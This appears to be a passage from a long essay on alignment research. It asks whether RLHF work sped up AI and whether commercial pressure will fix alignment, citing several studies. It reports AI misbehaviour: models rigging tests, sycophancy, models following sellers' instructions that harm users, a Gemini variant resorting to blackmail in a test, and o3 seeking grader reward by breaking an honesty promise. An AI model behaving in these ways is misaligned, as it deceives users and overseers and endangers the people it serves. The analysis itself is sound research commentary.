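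Two OpenAI models from 2022 allow a rough comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning. Text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. Text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, was trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year noticed a bigger improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 than from 002 to 003. Another, who had been unimpressed by 002 in small Turing tests, found ChatGPT much better at conversation.

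These are impressions, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models. 002 also depended on human ratings, so the comparison shows roughly what a company could achieve with ratings but no reinforcement learning. A company that had never thought of collecting ratings might have done much worse.

Habryka recalled, though he wasn't certain, that Christiano had once argued that capabilities researchers would already be working on RLHF if it were a commercial bottleneck. ChatGPT's success makes that kind of reasoning look weak, whichever of them is right about what caused it. Companies had either neglected a published method for five years or failed to put a free chat window on models that developers had been able to use since March. Either way, they were slow to act on a commercial incentive. This weakens premise 1 only slightly, but it is a problem for premise 3, which needs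 mainstream researchers to deliver in time.

### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's valuation and setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited RLHF with most of this. Christiano called the figure unreasonable and asked how it fitted into total investment, so Habryka worked it out:

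1. Total investment in AI in 2023 would be about $200–500 billion.
2. That total could vary by about half, or $100–250 billion, depending on markets and on how well products did.
3. About half of the variation, or $50–125 billion, came from products and the excitement around them.
4. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that, which seemed reasonable for the biggest AI product in years.

Christiano had complained that if every important event had an effect this large, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation, but he later pointed out the flaw in this reasoning. Independent events partly cancel out, because some raise investment and others lower it, so to find the typical total you add the squares of their effects and take the square root. If 100 independent events each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the typical overall swing is √(100 × 10²), or $100 billion,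 rather than the $1,000 billion you would get by simply adding the effects.

Christiano accepted the $10 billion figure once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining AI investment. It came to 2–5% of the total. If AI progress were proportional to investment, a year of 2–5% more investment would save 1–2.6 weeks. Christiano guessed 1–2 weeks, or less than a week if the extra money came in only one year. He estimated that the ChatGPT release as a whole saved 1–4 weeks.

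Habryka thought the money drawn in by ChatGPT would go more directly toward AGI than most AI investment, and so would shorten timelines 3–5 times as much. Multiplying Christiano's 1–2 weeks by that factor gives 3–10 weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and he expected new investment to attract more. His final estimate was 8–16 weeks, but he didn't show how much each of these last two considerations added.

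| Estimated speed-up | Whose estimate | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few days | Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 |
| Less than 1 week | Christiano | 2–5% more AI investment in a single year |
| 1–4 weeks | Christiano | The ChatGPT release as a whole |
| 8–16 weeks | Habryka | ChatGPT's effect, including the race it started |

The first and last rows estimate different things. ChatGPT needed GPT-3.5 and a chat interface as well as RLHF, and Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. Half of his estimate would be 4–8 weeks.

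Even that assumes nobody else would have caused the same excitement soon afterwards. Christiano expected that without ChatGPT, the public would have noticed language models when GPT-4 came out, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT started a flow of $10 billion a year that much earlier, it added about $3 billion.

### Bing's "Sydney" chatbot

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot, code-named Sydney, to its search engine Bing. Sydney told a reporter that it loved him and threatened some users. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, had guessed that Microsoft trained it with supervised examples and no RLHF. Habryka thought Sydney might be a natural experiment in doing without RLHF. If the guess was right, Sydney was what a company got from the next best method after a few months' work, and Habryka considered it "economically unviable".

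A commenter agreed with Branwen that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, and thought supervised training on highly rated answers could do much better. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's early-2022 chatbot LaMDA did not, even though neither had used RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and users were planting pages for it to find.

The commenter who raised the planted pages also noted that average test scores are a poor guide to how well a product will hold up when people try to make it misbehave. One guess in the discussion was that RLHF improves good answers only modestly but does more to prevent bad ones. If so, Christiano could be right that the two OpenAI models differed modestly and Habryka could be right that the commercial effect was large, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about its worst answers.

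Habryka was willing to bet that Sydney's failures would remain far worse than ChatGPT's if Microsoft relied only on more supervised training. Microsoft's first response was to limit the length of conversations, which was cruder than either supervised training or RLHF.

Sydney doesn't settle the dispute, because it differed from ChatGPT in several ways and people were guessing at how it was trained. But if Habryka is right that supervised training wasn't good enough, a company without RLHF would have had a public embarrassment and an excellent reason to find something better. The more RLHF mattered to sales, the more each month of head start sped up the industry, and the fewer months other companies would probably have needed to catch up.

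### Who would have done it instead

Three years later, Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, sided with Habryka in *What just happened?* (2026). He cites Sydney, along with OpenAI's finding that raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Ngo takes the larger model to have already had supervised training, which would make the finding strong evidence for RLHF. He also relays Beth Barnes's caution that the finding probably overstates the benefit, because OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please its raters.

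His account of who built the first chatbots is more informative. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the internet, and a researcher on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Schulman had worked on WebGPT, and Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. That makes Schulman a weaker example of someone who would have developed RLHF without the alignment field. But when Habryka raised Schulman's interest in safety, Christiano answered that Schulman wanted to make useful things and would have gone ahead regardless.

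The story at DeepMind is similar. Irving moved there from OpenAI, pushed the company to take language models seriously, and led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot that used RLHF. DeepMind announced Sparrow in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, so Habryka's count missed a laboratory. This hardly weakens his argument, because the pipelines at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all traced back to the same small group of people. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected RLHF to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy", but he later concluded that a real chatbot needed it.

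None of this shows how long other people would have taken to develop RLHF. Nobody needed to reinvent the method once OpenAI had published its results and some of its researchers had moved to competitors. University groups had been working on preference-based reinforcement learning since about 2011, but before GPT-3 they had no language model that could have become a popular assistant. The basic idea was in print, human ratings were fairly cheap and chatbots were starting to look profitable, so a delay of a year or two seems more plausible than a decade.

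Ngo warns that this kind of reasoning can mislead, because many of the people who might have built ChatGPT if OpenAI hadn't were also alignment researchers who told themselves that someone else would do it. Suppose three alignment teams could each build RLHF, and any of them would if the other two didn't. Each team can truthfully say that its own work made no difference, yet RLHF would have arrived later if all three had declined. The same reasoning can also assign too much credit. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined two founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. Each can claim credit for the whole company, so their separate impacts add up to twice the total.

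A funder asking whether mainstream research would have produced RLHF should imagine removing all the alignment researchers, not just Christiano. That would also remove some of the work on scaling up language models. According to Ngo, Amodei justified scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly by arguing that it would help alignment research, which needed models good enough to learn from human feedback. Ngo believes Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI. Christiano has said that the best argument that safety-minded researchers did harm is about their role in training language models, not about RLHF.

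### What a head start is worth

One of Christiano's critics argued that his work on RLHF was neutral if others would have developed it anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have, because it made AI more capable. Christiano disagreed with both claims. "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters," he wrote, adding that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. He also argued that if RLHF was not inevitable, its harm still had to be compared with its benefits.

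His reply is right, but it applies equally to the harm. For the part of the effect that is only a matter of timing,

net effect = months of head start × (benefit per month − harm per month)

If RLHF would have arrived six months later without alignment researchers, they deserve credit for six months of its benefits and blame for six months of its harms. It would be inconsistent for Christiano to excuse the harm as inevitable while taking credit for everything RLHF made possible, or for a critic to blame him for all the investment that followed ChatGPT while saying the benefits would have come anyway.

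Some effects could outlast the head start. Christiano hoped to steer companies towards a clean method with a reward they could adjust, before they settled on a collection of quick fixes. Habryka worried most that ChatGPT would bring more companies into the race, and he considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the existing leaders.

Developing RLHF earlier also gave researchers more time to study how it fails, but if it brought dangerous AI forward, it left less time for other preparation. Suppose, with an invented figure, that alignment researchers brought RLHF forward by 12 months. If this also brought dangerous AI forward by 4 weeks, the top of Christiano's range for ChatGPT, researchers gained 11 months to study RLHF's failures, while everyone preparing for AI in other ways lost one. At Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks, they gained about eight months and everyone else lost nearly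 four. If RLHF would otherwise have arrived only four months later, a 16-week loss would cancel almost the whole gain. Christiano didn't estimate how much later RLHF would have arrived without alignment researchers, and said only that it would have got done later, "when it mattered".

Christiano's objection about waiting is strong because extra months of study help only if researchers can use them. RLHF's head start did little for debate as long as debate did not work on the available models. Ngo goes further and writes that, to a first approximation, the next step after RLHF never came. Companies handed more and more of the checking to AI systems instead of developing principled ways for people to verify what those systems do.

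Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems whose work is hard to judge, disagreed in the comments. He argued that researchers should study the simple method before the complicated one. If they had started with debate and it seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the debate had helped or whether the human ratings alone were responsible. This is a good reason to do RLHF before debate, but it doesn't show that anyone needed to do it years before debate could work.

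Part of the harm may also cancel out over time. Christiano told Patel that if AI development slowed by a year, developers would later make up perhaps half to two-thirds of the delay by quickly making the easy improvements they had missed. By the same reasoning, a speed-up of 8–16 weeks would shrink to about 3–8 weeks. He also thought the publicity around ChatGPT had probably done more harm than good, but much less harm than speeding up AI in general, because the publicity made governments start preparing earlier.

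Ngo distrusts this reasoning because people can use it to defend speeding up almost any part of AI development. Marks, who otherwise defended the work on RLHF, agreed that such arguments looked bad in retrospect. Ngo doubts that anyone can reliably estimate what would have happened without RLHF, and by default he would treat arguments based on such estimates as rationalisation. Another commenter replied that there was no great alternative to trying.

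A funder considering similar work today can act without knowing how many weeks ChatGPT took off AI timelines. If she expects companies to produce a method within two years, she should ask the researchers what they would do with it before then, and whether today's models are good enough for that work.

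## What commercial incentives improve and what they leave alone

After ChatGPT showed that RLHF could sell a product, other companies adopted it without any urging from alignment researchers. Some people expect the same commercial pressure to solve all of alignment. They argue that companies compete to sell AI systems that customers can rely on, so they will end up aligning those systems whether or not anyone there worries about catastrophe. This is a much broader version of premise 1, because it extends the incentive from booking flights to everything that safety needs.

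People often confuse the claim that market pressure will lead companies to get alignment right with the stronger claim that ordinary training methods already suffice. If methods such as careful labelling, RLHF, and using earlier models to check the data are enough, companies hardly need market pressure. But the market claim can be true even if they aren't enough, because customers' complaints might lead companies to fund better ones.

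Evidence that ordinary methods fail therefore doesn't refute the market claim. For example, an obvious way to rid a model of a bad habit is to delete the training examples that display it, but Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that this often works surprisingly poorly. Their team at Google DeepMind studied a version of Gemini trained only to imitate examples. It got confused about the date and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Replacing the example answers to small sets of prompts with another model's answers removed both habits, but dropping those prompts altogether did not. An assistant that gets the date wrong annoys customers, so Google still has a commercial reason to keep looking for a fix. Failures count against the market claim when companies leave them alone because fixing them would not help sales.

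### Agents that customers have to trust

A firm that gives its bookkeeping to an AI agent wants the agent to follow instructions, keep client data private and report its own mistakes. A software company doesn't want an agent that makes a broken program pass its tests by writing the expected answers into the code. These customers have a direct interest in alignment, which grows as they let agents work unsupervised for longer.

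Suppose, for illustration, that a bookkeeping agent saves $50 of labour per task, but 2% of its tasks contain a hidden fault that costs $2,000 to fix. The faults cost an average of $40 per task, so the agent's net value is $10 per task. Raising the labour saved to $55 would increase that to $15, while halving the fault rate would increase it to $30. Companies have also worked harder on making models capable and cheap than on making them trustworthy, so the easier improvements may now be in trustworthiness. This argument is stronger for office agents than for chatbots, because nobody wants bookkeeping software to be addictive.

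Some evidence suggests that commercial pressure works. Programmers complained that Claude Sonnet 3.7 rigged tests, and when Anthropic launched its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it advertised them as 65% less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to take shortcuts on tasks susceptible to them.

Developers can also make such improvements fairly predictably. The researchers behind *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrowed from population genetics to forecast how a language model's habits would change during reinforcement learning. They used two quantities: how common a habit is before that training begins, and how much more reward the model earns by showing it. Across 318 training runs, changes to the reward function accurately predicted how far misbehaviour would fall. For the reward itself they used the equation

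dR/dt = κη × σ

where R is the average reward, κη is a constant that sets how fast the training recipe learns, and σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the scores for different answers to the same question. If four answers score 0, 0, 1 and 1, the spread is 0.5 and the model has something to learn from. If all four score 1, the spread is zero and learning stops. The researchers fitted the constant on a single run, and their predictions of how much each part of the reward would rise had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.

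The equation also shows when complaints stop helping. If an honest report and a well-disguised false one get the same score, the difference between them adds nothing to the spread, so training doesn't favour honesty. In the bookkeeping example, the developer earns more by reducing the faults that the firm discovers and pays for. It earns nothing extra by reducing faults that harm the firm's clients or come to light years later. Many buyers will be reasonably happy with an agent that appears to do a good job and passes its audits, so it isn't obvious who would pay for research on whether the agent would behave differently if nobody could check.

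### Feeds that people use but say they don't want

Social media companies have inferred people's preferences from their behaviour for much longer than chatbot companies have, and on an enormous scale. Their record is the longest test of what commercial value learning does when it achieves the companies' own goals.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm showed people with what those people said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. For each one, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

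Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely users were to engage with them, such as by replying, reposting or lingering for at least two minutes. The company's own experiments had shown that it kept people on the site longer than a chronological feed did. Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. That gap is small. If ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet from the chronological feed would be rated higher than one chosen by the algorithm about 55% of the time. The algorithm's political tweets were also angrier by 0.75 standard deviations, a much larger difference, and it left people feeling worse about the political side they opposed.

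Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm to leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their algorithms on whether users come back. A supporter of the market claim would reason similarly. But this prediction was the only one of the study's five main hypotheses that the data didn't support. People felt happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The researchers then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own ratings. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's side and about as much towards the other side. A platform that served its users' stated wishes more faithfully might therefore do little for the people those users dislike. The re-sorted feed may also have lacked civil tweets from the other side because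 there were only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked for engagement.

Platforms have commercial reasons both to consider what users say they value and to keep optimizing for engagement. At a workshop that Milli and colleagues describe, 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer surveys about posts and use those predictions in ranking, and that doing so can improve retention. But engagement still dominates ranking, partly because platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks. Advertisers also pay for attention, so a user's dissatisfaction costs the platform money only if she spends less time there.

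A later study of the same platform, renamed X, used a different method and found a mismatch between users' values and those the feed algorithm promoted (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*). In autumn 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and they used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. Users' own values had a rank correlation of +0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

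Their explanation is that people like and repost what they agree with but often reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, yet the code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If this explanation is right, Twitter could bring its feed closer to users' values by changing a few weights. The researchers haven't tested their explanation causally, and their data on personal engagement came from 149 people.

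Users also thought the algorithm's choices agreed slightly with their values. A traveller who gets the wrong flight knows whom to complain to, but a user who feels vaguely worse after half an hour of reading may blame the other party or her own lack of willpower.

### Flattery

Chatbot companies ask people which answer they prefer. This should reflect people's considered wishes better than counting clicks does, but people also prefer flattery. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

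OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before release, the update did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, so it relied on the trial results, a choice it later called wrong.

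Three days is very quick, and supporters of the market claim can fairly point to it. But the update was an extreme case because the updated model praised plainly bad ideas. Users posted the most absurd examples online within hours, and they would have had less to post if the bias had been slighter.

Training can turn a slight bias in ratings into a strong habit, for the same reason that a 60% preference for short answers became 98% in the earlier example. If 55% of raters preferred the more flattering of two answers, a model that initially flattered users half the time would end up flattering them 88% of the time.

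Experiments suggest that people have such a bias. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with a user's mistaken belief over a correct one. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford ran two experiments in 2025 with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again.

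A chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel looks like a better product to a company that watches ratings and return visits, and the other person in the quarrel isn't a customer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many paying users missed the older model's warmth that the company brought it back.

### When the customer is the seller

Many companies buy access to a model and use it to serve their own customers. The developer's paying customer is then a business, such as a shop or travel agency, whose interests can conflict with those of the person using the model.

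*The Missing Red Line* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested eight models from late 2025 in 32 scenarios where a seller's most profitable products were also the most harmful to the user. The scenarios covered health supplements, investments, contracts, travel and household goods. Each had five versions, ranging from neutral instructions to telling the model that revenue was the only metric and that it should leave out warnings that might put off a buyer. One AI model played the user, and another scored the conversations for harmful compliance from 1 to 10. A score of 7 or more counted as a catastrophic failure. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, was also one of the models under test, but its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of human judges, and a check for favouritism found almost none.

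| Model | Catastrophic failures under commercial pressure | Correlation between severity of harm and compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | −0.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 0.19 |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% | 0.29 |

With neutral instructions, the average score was 1.08, so the models nearly always protected the user. Harmful compliance was about six times as high with the most extreme instructions. Grok 4.1 told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from asking a doctor. Gemini 3 Pro described a cleaning product in its written reasoning as "a dangerous, potentially lethal cocktail", then recommended it.

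None of the eight models resisted more, to a statistically significant degree, when the potential harm was greater, and five complied significantly more in the scenarios with the worst potential harm. The scenarios were simulated and in English only, and the simulated user was trying to draw out bad behaviour, so the percentages don't estimate how often real shoppers come to harm. Commercial instructions also don't account for all of the harmful behaviour. Under neutral instructions that told it to put customers' safety first, Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old plan a trip to Syria, including a fake cultural exchange programme to show her parents.

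The first two rows of the table show that developers could largely prevent these failures with 2025 methods. Petrova and Burden think Claude's result probably came from training that dealt with conflicts between the business and the user. The other six models failed far more often, and their developers sold them anyway. A seller who instructs a model to favor the business over the user won't complain when it obeys, and most users never learn what the instructions were. Users who find out can sue or go to the press, which gives developers some reason to care, but apparently too little to have closed the gap by late 2025.

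### Pleasing the grader

Commercial pressure should work best against reward hacking, since customers hate faked test results. But a model that cheats on a test may have learned either one bad trick or a much more general habit of working out what will be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. A model that acts on this general habit is called reward-seeking. Whenever the grader rewards what the customer wants, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that is trying to do the task well.

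Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. The team, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed too:

1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing what the grader rewards and what some other authority wants. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set swaps the two.
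2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared how they behaved.

A model that reads only that graders like a certain style of code may conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to please users. This problem spoiled the researchers' earlier attempts, and they solved it by setting the grader against another authority. They also kept the grader's wishes out of the prompt, because capable models can spot the test. GPT-5.5, for instance, recognised a prompt containing those wishes as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

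They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Ratio of the odds |
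| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 68 |

Even before it saw any documents, the later version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. By default, it behaved much as if it believed that graders reward finishing. Its tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training across 14 coding tests on harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Its choices between users and OpenAI's leadership changed comparatively little. Nobody set out to teach o3 to please its grader, so the habit was probably a by-product of training it to be good at its work.

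Customers never used these versions of o3, and safety training might have changed the result. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a small project for a training course, and o3 had probably gone through far more reinforcement learning. Still, the result suggests that such training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

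Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. A team from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published the framework in December 2026. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as reward-seeking.

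Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 training steps. If she uses them all on one kind of task, the model gets 10,000 steps of practice at tricks that work only on that kind of task. If she divides them evenly among 100 kinds, it gets only 100 steps of practice at each kind's tricks. But working out what the grader wants is useful in all 100, so if that skill carries over between tasks, the model still gets 10,000 steps of practice at it.

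An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, turned this intuition into a toy model. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it takes over, and the boundary is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. *Physics of RL* warns against taking the details seriously. The model assumes, for instance, that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a reward-seeker do it. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks and doesn't involve seeking reward, so varied training could favour honest general skills just as much.

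If the prediction holds, it weakens the market claim. Customers want agents that can do many kinds of work, so companies train them on many kinds of tasks. Commercial pressure would then encourage the general habit behind cheating, even as it reduces the cheating that customers notice.

### What companies and universities publish

If market pressure covered most of what safety needs, published research should roughly cover it too. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* classifies 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI, about one in eight, as work on safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies and six American universities and were published between January 2020 and March 2025. Companies increasingly focused their research on alignment and on testing models before release, while interest in problems that arise once models are in use, such as bias, declined.

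This is less encouraging for alignment than it sounds, because the category covers any adjustment of a trained model, including fine-tuning and learning from human or AI feedback. Making a chatbot more pleasant to use would qualify. The number of alignment papers under this definition can grow without anyone studying how to supervise work that people can't check.

Alignment test scores have a similar problem. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether popular safety tests measure anything beyond a model's capability. The researchers combined 26 chat models' results on tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, using the weighted mix of tests on which the models differed most. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking.

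Scores on MT-Bench, which has a language model grade answers to 80 multi-part questions, had a 79% correlation with capability. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models, the correlation was 62%. The capability tests themselves had an average correlation of about 68%, so these two measures of alignment behaved much like capability tests. Scores on both also rose with the amount of computing used in training. Some models without any chat training beat many chat models on MT-Bench.

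This partly supports the market claim. If preference scores rise as models become more capable, companies will raise them anyway, and a funder who pays for higher scores is paying for an improvement that would have happened without her. But Ren and colleagues add that if dangerous failures persist as capability grows, these tests are not detecting them. Their sample also ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, and differences that big would show up on almost any test. Petrova and Burden's models were all large and recent, yet their failure rates ranged from 0% to 41%, so some safety properties depend on developers' choices.

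A newer survey, *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026), looked for subjects that research leaves out. It covered technical documents on seven families of models from American and Chinese companies, along with papers at leading AI conferences, from 2022 to 2025. The companies consistently covered discrimination and hate speech and gave increasing attention to cyberattacks and weapons, but they said little about people becoming addicted to AI systems or losing skills by relying on them. Of the roughly 18,000 papers the conferences accepted in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten dealt with effects on users' thinking or mental health. Over the whole period, the search found two papers on addiction and none on lost skills.

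The search relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, so it may have missed papers that used other terms, including some on sycophancy. It also didn't cover loss of control over AI. But the neglected subjects resemble the failures that don't reduce sales, such as overreliance, since people who depend too heavily on an assistant are loyal customers.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the pattern, which they admit rest largely on their own perception. Companies attend to what the law requires and to what makes users trust a product. Researchers prefer harms they can identify in a piece of text, and problems on which they can expect quick progress. Finally, academics tend to study what companies study, because universities depend on the industry's models and computing and lose staff to it. To the extent that this last reason is true, universities won't reliably fill the gaps that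 companies leave.

### What markets fix, and the exceptions

In most of these cases, markets fix a failure when buyers see it, dislike it and can trace it to the product. GPT-4o's flattery met all three conditions and lasted only days. Users shown a feed of angry posts misjudge what the algorithm is doing, so they can't trace the problem to the product. Users don't dislike mild flattery, so it fails the second condition. Buyers don't see that a model is pleasing its grader until the grader rewards something they don't want.

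Companies fix some failures that no buyer complained about. Few customers ask a chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents, but developers train it to refuse because of the law, their reputations or their own convictions. OpenAI supplied researchers and unreleased versions of o3 for a study that made its training look worse. Liability law and ordinary safety standards may cover whatever the market misses, as some people expect, but that is different from claiming that customer demand will fix these failures, and it needs evidence about governments. Companies' alignment-focused work doesn't support the claim about customer demand either.

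Other failures meet all three conditions and persist. More than a year after Anthropic advertised models that took fewer shortcuts, the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Højmark and colleagues report that it had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested in the same way. Buyers can dislike cheating and still buy a model that cheats, because they can't get its useful abilities without the cheating. In the bookkeeping example, an agent that saves $50 a task with a 1% fault rate is worth $30. An agent that saves $80 with a 2% fault rate is worth $40, so the firm will choose it.

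The most important exception for safety is the one Christiano described, in which a company trains a model against bad behaviour but the model keeps seeking reward. The model may have learned only that graders now check for that behaviour in that kind of task. Højmark and colleagues cite early evidence for this from their previous work, where training against misbehaviour carried over to new situations much less well when the model was more aware of its graders. The company has no commercial reason to keep looking for the problem once complaints stop.

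## Does better preference learning make AI safer or only bring it sooner?

When an alignment researcher fixes a problem that customers would have complained about, the company has less work to do and may release its product sooner. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, argued that preference learning research does little more than that. He was a research scientist at Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, so he was criticising research that his own colleagues had helped to build.

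Critch accepts premise 1 more fully than most people, but he rejects premise 2. He expects companies to learn what their customers want, and he thinks humanity could still die out if they succeed. He advises people who want to prevent extinction to choose other fields.

### Ten fields and their scores

Critch scored ten existing fields of AI research out of 10 for helpfulness, educational value and neglect. Helpfulness is the degree to which work in the field would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad, allowing for the possibility that other people use the results harmfully. Educational value is how much a researcher worried about existential risk would learn from the field. Neglect is how far the field's technical progress falls short of what Critch thought it needed, so a fashionable field can still be neglected. He called the scores entirely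 subjective and gave almost no weight to other researchers' judgement.

| Field | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of decision-makers) | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Reinforcement learning with many AI systems | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
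| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability (making AI decisions understandable) | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

### Why preference learning scored 1 out of 10

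Advertisers need to know what people will click on, so companies have long paid for preference learning. Critch expected companies to use new results to model consumers "just well enough to create products they want to use". He attributed the recent interest in learned reward functions to the growth of reinforcement learning. He thought that if another kind of training replaced reinforcement learning, preference learning for that kind would soon follow.

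He made the same case in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). He described the Netflix challenge, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films, as an alignment problem. He thought alignment research was growing quickly because AI becomes very profitable once it does what the customer wants, and that existential risk had little to do with it.

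Critch also thought faster progress had a drawback. If developers can get powerful systems to do what users want, they will deploy those systems sooner, and governments will have less time to agree on treaties about their use.

His main reason, though, was that he expected the worst risks to come from many people and many AI systems acting at once. He compared these risks to car pollution, where each driver gets to work on time and does herself almost no harm, but everyone suffers when everyone drives. Each AI system could likewise do what its owner wants while all of them together ruin the conditions people need to live. He also compared the danger to a medical appointment where the receptionist, the insurance specialist and the doctor all want the patient to get care, yet she ends up with a large bill that is nobody's fault in particular. In a 2021 follow-up, *What Multipolar Failure Looks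 Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch told several stories in which AI leads to human extinction although no single person or machine is the cause.

He still gave preference learning 4 out of 10 for educational value, because machines may need to understand people's wish to go on existing in order to respect it. He told the Future of Life Institute that someone fascinated by what values are should study them. But he advised people with no preference between robustness and transparency to choose transparency, and those with no preference between transparency and problems with many stakeholders to work on the stakeholder problems.

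### When companies decide to deploy

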